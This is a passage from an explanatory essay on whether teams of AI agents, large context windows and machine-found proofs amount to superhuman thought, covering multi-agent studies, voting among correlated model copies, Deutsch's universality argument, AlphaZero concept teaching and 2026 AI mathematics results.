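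|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | Nothing | Never |
| Ordinary agent team | Messages and shared files | After the sender finishes them |
| Hogwild! | Everything, including unfinished paragraphs | Token by token |
| Group Think | Everything, including unfinished sentences | Token by token |

Copies in LatentMAS also share a cache, but each waits for the previous one to finish. Rodionov and colleagues call the communication in Hogwild! "telepathic". But because the workers have the same weights, sharing the cache saves Bob the time of processing Alice's text without giving him any information beyond what she has written.

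### Does it help to read unfinished work?

Rodionov and colleagues tested QwQ-32B on 817 mathematics problems that usually take thousands of tokens to solve. They compared results after the same number of steps. Each worker, a copy of the model, wrote one token per step, so two workers wrote twice as much as one. Two workers were more accurate than one, and three or four reached the answer sooner still. The improvement was smaller when two copies worked separately and the model then read both attempts before answering, so at least part of the benefit came from workers reading each other's work as they wrote, not just from writing more.

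On one graphics card, a single worker took 417 seconds to write 8,192 tokens, two working together took 228, and four took 121. The workers needed reminders to co-operate. After every thousand tokens, the software prompted one worker to check whether its work was redundant. Often, though not always, the worker recognized redundant work and changed course. The smallest models tested lost track of the task.

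The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how well two workers collaborated, on a scale from 1 to 6. Workers that saw each other's tokens immediately scored significantly higher than workers that saw only finished paragraphs. This is the most direct evidence that seeing unfinished text matters, but the ratings measure how collaborative the text looks to another model, not whether the answers are right.

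Hsu and colleagues gave the thinkers simpler tasks, such as listing 100 male names. N thinkers filled the list almost N times as fast as one until it was nearly complete. Their only instruction was to avoid duplicates, but they divided up the subject, with some listing ancient Greek and Roman names and others Chinese or Japanese ones. Four thinkers took half as long as one to find the shortest routes between five points in a network.

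On programming problems, a single chain of thought stalled far from a solution, while four or more thinkers often came close to one. If two thinkers began the same part, the others quickly detected the overlap and switched to other parts. The score counted a part as complete if correct code for it appeared anywhere in the group's reasoning, so a high score did not require a working program. Thinkers that could read each other's text did about as well as independent threads when each was limited to few tokens. Their advantage grew with more threads or longer texts, because the independent threads increasingly repeated one another.

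Neither group trained its models for this kind of work, so training might improve the results considerably. Yandex Research, where several of the Hogwild! researchers work, has since extended the method in *The KV cache as an agent runtime*. One thread reasons while another talks to the user, and both read the same memory. This cut the wait for the first words of an answer by a factor of up to 80. Yandex Research suggests that some agents in a team could become different views of one shared state instead of separate runs of a model, but warns that models trained to work in sequence may act on outdated information or duplicate work.

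Threads with a shared cache are closer to one mind than to a committee by Sotala and Valpola's standard, at least for what they write to it. But the economist in their example gains from merging with the physicist because the physicist knows things he does not. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so they can share only what each has found or worked out since the task began.

### Teams that exchange finished messages

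Most agent teams in use work like committees. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the work and starts several subagents, which search the web in parallel and report back. A team with Claude Opus 4 as leader and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found the answers by dividing the companies among its members, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

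The team also did far more work. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The 90.2 per cent gain may therefore come largely from extra searching and thinking, which a single agent might also have done if given the time.

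Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving single agents and teams similar computing budgets. They compared one agent with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows average success rates for the single agent and the best kind of team. The last two columns show how far the best and worst kinds of team differed from the single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

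| Task | One agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information online | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis divides well, since one agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news. Making a wall in Minecraft is harder to divide because it takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft the wall. Teams assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and they spent much of their budget on messages. Every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent at fixing software bugs.

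Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks, which they offer as a practical rule, not a law. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. With the same limit on how much it could write, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and subject and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it was behind by an average of 28 percentage points. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

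However, the team had a serious design fault. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the planning agent's orders for changes exactly as written. A better-designed team might have lost by less. Still, other studies that Yang and Shi review had similar results. In one, a single agent was best or tied for best at every thinking budget except the smallest.

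Larger teams also take more computation to co-ordinate. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied teams of copies and found that performance rose with the number of agents and then fell. The number of tokens grew with the square of the team's size, so doubling a team roughly quadrupled the tokens it used.

### Teams of 16, hundreds and 10,000

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the resulting 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. The agents didn't always divide the work well. Fanatical Futurist (2026), a technology blog, reports that all 16 got stuck on the same kernel bug at once. Carlini solved this by compiling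 most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new one, so that the agents ran into different bugs.

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026), Wilson Lin of the programming-software company Cursor describes larger teams, in which planner agents divide a goal into smaller and smaller jobs and worker agents do them. Cursor asked teams of agents to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation alone. The newest version of the system, using the model Grok 4.5, passed 80 per cent of a hidden set of tests within four hours. The previous version got out of control, and Cursor had to pause it before the second hour. Both versions used the same model on the same task, so the difference came from better co-ordination.

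The new system recorded up to about 1,000 code changes per second, and Cursor had to write its own software to keep track of them. At that speed, two planners working independently may build the same feature in incompatible ways, a fault Lin calls "split-brain design". Threads with a shared cache might avoid this by reading each other's plans, but the published tests of Hogwild! and Group Think used only small groups on much smaller tasks.

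The largest documented team worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had found a three-dimensional solution that "blows up", meaning that a quantity in it becomes infinite (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars". The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI figures quoted by MarketScale, a business news site. A single thread writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to produce that much, so the agents had to work in parallel to get an answer in a useful time.

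According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, groups of agents followed different lines of reasoning while OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas between them. The result therefore does not show that 10,000 agents form a larger mind. The agents also ran on a new internal model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and without results from a smaller team using the same model, nobody can tell how much the number of agents contributed.

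In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that using more agents solves many problems faster but does little to make harder problems solvable, and that the gains shrink quickly. He concedes that he has less experimental data than he would like. His projections run to a billion agents, far more than any experiment has tested, and better ways of dividing problems could change those projections, as Cursor's improvement suggests.

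### Eleven copies are not eleven opinions

Copies might still add intelligence by correcting each other's mistakes. Suppose 11 copies each answer a question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six copies are right:

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11,

which is about 92 per cent. C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 11. If all the copies are right or wrong together, the vote adds nothing and accuracy stays at 70 per cent.

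Real copies fall in between. They have the same weights, so they tend to get the same questions wrong, even though each picks its tokens partly at random. For example, each copy might have a 90 per cent chance of answering correctly on three quarters of the questions and a 10 per cent chance on the rest. Its average is still 70 per cent, but the majority gets nearly all the first group right and nearly all the second group wrong.

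| How the copies' errors are related | One copy | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 92% |
| All copies agree on half the questions, independent on the rest | 70% | 81% |
| A quarter of the questions mislead most copies | 70% | 75% |
| All copies always agree | 70% | 70% |

Adding more copies cannot fix this. In the second row, even a million copies would reach only 85 per cent, because they would still be wrong together on 15 per cent of the questions. In the third row, 11 copies already reach the limit. The correlation between two copies' errors is 0 in the first row, 0.5 in the second, about 0.57 in the third and 1 in the last. The second and third rows show that similar correlations can produce quite different voting results, so correlation alone does not determine how useful a vote will be.

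Kim and colleagues measured how far mistakes spread through a team of agents. The "error amplification" was 17.2 when agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs, compared with 4.4 when a lead agent checked the work first. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failures of co-ordination, not the increase in wrong answers. By a direct count of failed tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The lead agent's checks evidently helped, even though that agent was also a language model.

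Yang and Shi's policy adviser, which ran on the same model as the agents it advised, did not measurably reduce wrong changes to the database. It was a weak check, because it answered only when the planner asked and could not veto an order. Yang and Shi also cite a study in which a checker designed for airline conversations raised the share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points. Checks from outside the team, such as the GCC compiler in Carlini's project or a program that verifies proofs, are stronger still because they don't share the model's blind spots.

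### A million tokens in view

Some language models accept a million tokens at once, roughly 750,000 words or several long novels. They are a natural test of Bostrom's idea that a working memory larger than a person's four or five chunks might allow a new kind of understanding.

The way attention works gives some support to Bostrom's idea. In a model with full attention, each attention head compares every token with all the earlier ones as the model reads. For a million tokens, that is about 500 billion pairs. The model can therefore connect a remark near the end of a long file with a detail from the beginning, even if nobody has asked about either. A person who had forgotten the detail would have to reread the file, and might not know there was anything to look for.

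But a context of this size is more like papers spread over a desk than thoughts held in mind. Attention compares tokens two at a time, so a model needs several layers, or written notes, to relate five facts that are far apart in the text. The result also has to fit in the hidden state of one token, which holds far less than the whole context. And people have long-term memory as well as working memory, so an expert can recall thousands of relevant facts learned years ago.

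Developers' designs suggest that filling a large context has drawbacks. Lin thinks single agents drift on long jobs because they have to keep track of both the goal and the details. He suspects Cursor's teams of agents do well mainly because each agent has a small, clean context, and less because they work in parallel. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan separately because the system would cut off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.

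An agent's performance depends on what its context contains as well as on the context's length. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced a team with one agent that chose from a library of skills. The single agent performed nearly as well as the team and used far fewer tokens. But once the library grew past a certain size, the agent's choices got worse, mainly because some skills were easy to confuse with one another. Sorting the skills into groups, so that the agent first chose a group and then a skill, reduced the problem.

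A model can also have every fact it needs in its context and still fail to combine them. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' reading experiment, the small model did worse when given the documents themselves than when given two other agents' caches.

In the Minecraft experiments, however, a single agent that saw its whole history beat every kind of team, because each step depended on the last and messages between agents left things out. So a large memory in one place is an advantage for work that can't be divided among agents. It is less clear whether it also gives a new kind of understanding. A good test would have the model find a pattern that depends on many scattered facts, without written notes, and compare the model's performance with that of an expert who had plenty of time and paper. If the expert found the same pattern after a month, the model's advantage would be mostly speed.

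### What a human team can match

A well-run human team can do most of what an agent team does. It can divide a job, put someone in charge of the overall plan, keep shared files and have members review each other's work. Cursor's planners and workers resemble an ordinary company, and Lin compares them to the economist Ronald Coase's account of why firms exist.

People can watch each other's unfinished sentences appear in a shared document, but they can't read several of these closely while writing their own. With four Hogwild! workers, each writes about 17 tokens a second while taking in about 52 tokens, or some 40 words, from the other three. That is roughly ten times as fast as most people read, and the worker doesn't have to pause its own writing. A company also can't turn 16 employees into 10,000 overnight, all with the same training and ready to start on the same problem.

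Human teams have an advantage in checking work. Their members went to different schools, made different mistakes and remember different projects, so one may notice an error that another overlooks. For now, copies of the same model can share a memory most easily, but they are also the most likely to make the same mistakes. An agent team can gain some of the variety of a human team by using models from several developers, but those models can use each other's internal states only through a translator, if at all.

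## Are there thoughts that humans cannot have?

A person with a pencil can follow every path in a Coconut puzzle, and an expert with a month to spare might find a pattern that a model picks out while reading a million tokens. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that any mind can understand, given enough time, paper and help from computers. If he is right, digital minds can surpass humans only in speed and memory.

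### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes the main passages. Deutsch considers two things Rees might mean.

Deutsch argues that if human brains are too slow or have too little memory for some thoughts, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He relies on the idea of a universal computer, a machine that can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time. A person who can follow simple instructions and never runs out of paper meets this definition, so such a person could eventually compute anything that a machine can.

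People might also lack some ability that no amount of automation could replace. Deutsch regards this idea as "just another claim that the world is not explicable" and compares it to a belief in the supernatural. He writes that anyone who accepts a realm that only superhumans could explain might as well have kept believing the Greek myths.

He takes a similar view of AI. He guesses that any genuine AI would be a "general-purpose explainer", as people are, and expects it to reach that level in one jump rather than gradually. He admits that some of this is a tentative assumption.

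A well-developed mathematical theory supports the part about computation. No comparable theory defines explanation or shows that humans can explain everything. Some readers in the discussion doubt even the part about computation. One points out that a universal machine has unlimited memory and accepts any program, whereas nobody can wipe and reload a brain, which may have built-in ways of organising language and experience. Another answers that people can create more memory whenever they need it. Paper does add storage, but a person still has to bring what is written on it back into a small working memory.

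On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch faced the objection that many people seem unable to do things far simpler than explaining quantum computing. He answered that if 24 per cent of a population cannot read a driving licence, the cause must be their software, meaning what they have learned, and not their brains' hardware. He accepted that severe brain damage is different, because at some point a person would need better hardware. His argument therefore applies only to brains that have reached some threshold. Deutsch thinks that nearly every human brain has reached it, and that there is no comparable threshold higher up.

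### Could there be a second threshold?

Bostrom's comparison with animals suggests that there could be thoughts humans cannot have. Hardly anyone thinks a chimpanzee would master quantum theory, even with a thousand years and a good teacher. If one change in brain design let humans understand subjects that chimpanzees cannot, another change might let a mind understand subjects that humans cannot. Bostrom's concept of quality superintelligence does not depend on such thoughts existing, because it only requires a mind to surpass people in practice.

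Deutsch agrees that chimpanzees and humans differ in kind. He attributes the difference to the jump to universality, which can happen only once because a computer that can already run every program cannot gain a wider range of programs. Comparing humans with animals cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect a gap between chimpanzees and humans. They disagree about whether a further step beyond humans is possible, and nobody has observed one.

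The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human understanding has limits. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce an understanding of it. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so humans may be able to understand a theory that monkeys cannot. McGinn thinks humans may be closed to the solution of the mind–body problem, which asks how a physical brain produces conscious experience, and perhaps also to solutions of the problems of free will and personal identity. If so, more data would not help, because the obstacle is in human faculties.

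McGinn's position weakens Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural. Electrons are part of nature and have an explanation, even though no monkey can grasp it. There could also be natural explanations that no human can grasp. To rule this out, Deutsch would have to show that human ways of forming concepts have no such limit.

But McGinn's examples are problems that have long gone unsolved, perhaps only because they are difficult or badly posed. Some philosophers who think consciousness is beyond present understanding expect later science to explain it. McGinn's argument also gives no particular reason to think that a digital mind would do better. A reader in the Deutsch discussion also points out that nobody can give an example of a thought that humans cannot have, because giving the example would require having the thought; at most, people can notice that they are confused.

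### A network worked out by hand

A language model is a program, so in principle a person could run one with pencil and paper. Each token requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with a billion weights needs about two billion operations per token. At one operation a second, without breaks, one token would take 63 years and a 100-token answer more than 6,000 years. A single token from Qwen3-8B would take about 500 years. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote while working on the Navier–Stokes equations would take some eight trillion years even with the billion-weight model, or about 600 times the age of the universe.

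A crowd could work much faster, because most of these operations do not depend on one another. Qwen3-8B has a serial depth of about 2,880 steps, so several hundred million people, each doing one small sum per second, could produce a token in about 48 minutes if passing results along took no time.

Neither the lone calculator nor anyone in the crowd would need to know what the text was about. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for responding to Chinese symbols. His replies make sense to the people outside, although he doesn't understand them. A common response is that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the rules and the paper. A reader in the discussion says the same of Deutsch's pencil and paper. Whether or not the system understands, the person supplies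 only the arithmetic and can do it without having the thought.

The same reader gives a more familiar example. In kindergarten he knew enough arithmetic to learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, so he could have carried out any computation step by step. But he would not have known why he was doing it, and could not have worked out the procedure again if he forgot it. Nobody could have explained to him what group theory, a branch of algebra, implies for the physics of semiconductors.

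All of this is compatible with Deutsch's claim that people can create explanations as well as compute. Someone who simulated a network could also search its hidden states for patterns, with a computer's help, and try to work out why its answers are right. The hand calculation shows only that explaining a network's answers is a separate task from simulating it, and that universal computation does not guarantee success at explaining them.

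The reader thinks success might require changing the person. If engineers gradually added hardware to his brain, and he came to regard it as part of his mind, his future self might be able to understand anything, but might still be unable to explain it to his present self. This fits a version of Deutsch's view in which people have no fixed limits, but the reader has given up the claim that humans with their present brains have none.

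### Three meanings of "cannot"

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that philosophers should consider how much time and memory a computation needs. Those who discuss the limits of minds often ask only whether a machine or a person could compute something at all. Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Suppose one method for a problem of size n takes n² steps and another takes 2ⁿ. For n = 100, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second about 10³⁰. The second method would eventually solve the problem, but a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years, which makes the method useless in practice.

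Complexity theory gives some support to both sides of this question, and Aaronson does not claim that it makes philosophical problems disappear. The theory mostly ignores fixed differences in speed, and a person with a pencil is slower than a chip by an enormous but roughly fixed factor. By the theory's usual standards, a problem that is easy for the chip is therefore also easy for the person, as Deutsch's argument implies. But those standards assume that the person has enough time, and someone running a billion-weight model by hand would finish only one token in an 80-year life.

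The claim that humans cannot have some thought can therefore mean different things. It may mean that they cannot have it in principle, however much time, paper and teaching they get, which is what McGinn believes about the solution to the mind–body problem. It may mean that they cannot have it within a lifetime, as with the result of a calculation too long to finish by hand. Or it may mean only that nobody has had it yet, which was true of every scientific theory before someone thought of it.

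Evidence that a person cannot understand something in the time available is easy to mistake for evidence that humans could never understand it. A person who fails to understand something after ten years might succeed in the eleventh, so no amount of failure proves that understanding is impossible in principle. But an idea that takes more than a lifetime to understand can be just as unreachable in practice. Written records let people continue a long calculation after the person who started it has died, but each new reader has to build an understanding of it from the beginning.

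### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

If a machine has ideas that people have not yet had, the direct way to find out whether people can learn them is to extract some and try to teach them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many human chess concepts in its network, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues instead looked for concepts that human players lacked. An earlier version of their paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes the method and results in detail.

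They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's hidden states, which they could describe with a list of numbers, v. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and compared it with ones it rejected. They then searched for the simplest v that separated them at every step t:

make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻.

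Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the hidden states at step t of the preferred line and a rejected line, respectively. If the inequality holds, the preferred line has more of whatever v represents. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. Keeping the sum small leaves most of the numbers in v at zero, which helps exclude irrelevant information.

To find sophisticated ideas, they used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would be expected to score about 68 per cent against the other. Many of the resulting vectors could still represent familiar ideas, or apply to only one position. The researchers therefore tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving that concept. They kept only the concepts that this version could learn, which removed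 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because hidden states from human games could represent those concepts about as well as hidden states from AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, without any explanation in words. Afterward, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

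| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | +42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | +25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | +16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | +6 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it to that square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the opponent's king. Several moves later, that weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage. Without it, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". He solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

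All four players improved, but each was tested on only a few puzzles. Three of them had 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth had 16, and the fourth player's gain was a single extra correct answer. Together they went from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group that practised on ordinary AlphaZero positions, so the players may partly have learned to expect AlphaZero's style. The new puzzles may also have been easier. Sometimes a player mentioned AlphaZero's move in his notes and then chose a more familiar one, so the scores may understate what the players learned.

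The results still support Deutsch in an important way, because some of the best human players could begin to use these ideas after seeing a handful of examples, even though the ideas came from a mind with no human teachers. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero found them because it had never learned the usual rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early. If so, its advantage came from starting without habits, not from having a faculty that people lack.

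However, the method could not have found a chess concept that humans cannot understand. The researchers looked for concepts that a single direction can represent and kept those that another network could learn from examples. They did not test the rejected concepts on people. Even among the concepts they kept, there was one that a grandmaster seems not to have learned, which involved giving up material for more space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

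### Proofs that people can read, and one they cannot

The AI mathematics of 2026 provides more examples of ideas that people had not had. On 2 December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are rules that move every point of a space in a regular way. In a complex space of two or more finite dimensions, every such rule maps some smaller subspace, such as a line, into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether this also holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has well-behaved lengths and angles. Claude constructed a rule for which it does not.

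The paper is five pages long. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, contrasts that length with a century of research. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. Three separate programs also checked a version written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

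In October, OpenAI and Anthropic had each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that a list of simple conditions all hold. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, was that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's method as

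2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, however small, so the hypothesis is false.

When Fortnow wrote, two days after OpenAI released its proof, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler ones. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a month after the first proofs, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page version they describe as elementary and self-contained. In November, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026), a post by a blogger with a physics doctorate, outlined the argument for general readers. These are hard subjects, but in both cases people could follow the result soon after a machine found it.

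That is not yet true of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function that encodes the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude. He published it as Lean code with a four-page note and no paper, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The code is 17.4 million lines long, and six checking programs have accepted it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, is more confident in this proof than in any other he has encountered, but he also said, "I have no understanding of the proof, and nobody does."

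Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of a written version of the proof at about 60,000 pages. A mathematician who read one page an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 30 years to check every step, which could be a whole career. But Alpöge has said that he let the proof grow partly as a joke and that most of it is probably unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already written an outline of the strategy. Mathematicians have had the proof for only about two weeks, so it is best to say only that they do not understand it yet.

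### When a checked proof is not an understood one

Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had anticipated this problem in September. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying it, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI will supply true-or-false answers so quickly that there will be no time for this process. They write that ideas conceived by AI "would never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

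People could check a proof without understanding it long before AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls his first term as a graduate student in 1985, when his adviser gave him a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. Fortnow spent many hours checking every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he could not give any. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it. He also says he gave up on fully understanding several other famous human proofs.

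Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues instead that the standard of understanding has always changed, in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). People took decades to prove the classification of finite simple groups, and the proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. The same may be true of some AI proofs, which a "village" of mathematicians would have to interpret together.

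If that counts as human understanding, people can already have thoughts too large for any individual by dividing them up. But someone who knows one part of such a proof may never learn that a distant part exists, even when the two need to be connected. Sotala and Valpola's economist and physicist have the same difficulty, which a single mind that held the whole proof would avoid.

### Following an idea is easier than finding it

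Even if people fully understood these proofs, that would not show that they could have found them. In 3-SAT, for example, checking proposed values for 100 variables takes only one pass through the conditions, but finding suitable values by trying every combination could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. The new algorithm reduces the computation needed to search large problems, but it doesn't make finding a solution as easy as checking one.

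Mathematicians do not try proofs at random, and how quickly they simplified the refutation suggests that the necessary ideas were close to what they already knew. But they had a big advantage over earlier researchers, because they knew the hypothesis was false. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed that it was true, which gave people little reason to spend years looking for an algorithm that would refute it. Mazor and Pass credit themselves with the main ideas, but they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions, so their proof is not clear evidence of what people could do alone.

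Humans' long failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2026 does not settle the question either. Mathematicians tried for 167 years, whereas Alpöge's work with Claude took about six weeks. But a machine that did a thousand times as much mathematical work per week as a person would do 115 years of human work in six weeks, so speed alone could explain the result. Alpöge also guided the early stages, though he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, has a 940-page manuscript on a different approach, which Masullo says is far from ready. If he completes it, he will have shown that a human could prove the hypothesis.

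A fairer test would keep a machine's solution secret and see whether mathematicians could reach it themselves. They could receive one hint at a time, and the number they needed would measure how far they were from the solution. Success would show that the idea was within human reach, but if they failed, they might only have needed more time.

### Why proofs are a biased sample

Mathematical proofs are also the kind of machine thought that people are most likely to understand, because each step must be small enough for another person or a simple program to check. An idea that could not be broken into such steps would never appear among published proofs, even if a machine could think it.

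Formal checking adds a further selection effect, because whether a result comes with a computer-checked proof depends partly on how awkward its subject is to formalise, and not just on the depth of the idea. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a short, beautiful proof that depends on a statement so obvious that he did not mention it when he first presented the proof. Writing that statement in Lean is very complicated, because it requires a detailed account of how a computer would carry out the steps. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) calls the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human version's the "de Bruijn factor", which Fortnow suspects is very large in his own field.

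The choice of problems is also biased. People posed these questions, in terms that people had invented, and the models learned mathematics mostly from human writing. Companies may also have published solutions to the famous problems that happened to suit AI. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks this last objection was reasonable until November but does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as the result to watch for. He may be right, but the hypothesis is still a human question with a checkable answer, so we can learn little from it about questions that people would never think to ask.

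Finally, a proof leaves out most of the thinking that produced it. It shows that each step is valid, but not why anyone would try that step, or which other approaches seemed promising. A model might find a proof through a sense of where to look that no person could acquire, or by searching quickly with ordinary methods, and the published proof would be the same. AlphaZero's moves reveal a little more of this kind of judgment, because researchers can compare the lines it prefers with those it rejects. Trying to teach grandmasters the concepts that Schut and colleagues discarded, with months of practice instead of a few puzzles, would be a harder test of Deutsch's claim than another readable proof.

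## Do richer thought and faster thought multiply each other?

Speed alone could explain how Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in six weeks, but a digital mind could think both faster and better. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, considers both together. Sensemaker's *After AGI* describes minds that people could copy, speed up, pause and resume, and that could share experience. If the gains multiplied, a mind that was ten times as fast and had methods twice as good would get twenty times as much done. Whether they multiply depends mostly on how much of the work is waiting.

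### A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished two arguments that people often treat as one. In I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, each machine designs a more capable one. The speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, comes from machines designing faster hardware for themselves. Suppose processors double in speed every two years. If human-level AIs designed the processors and also ran on them, the first doubling would take two years. The designers would then work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on.

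These periods add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, at which point speed in theory becomes infinite. The designers still never have a better idea than they could have had at the start. Chalmers does not count a mind as more intelligent if it only runs faster.

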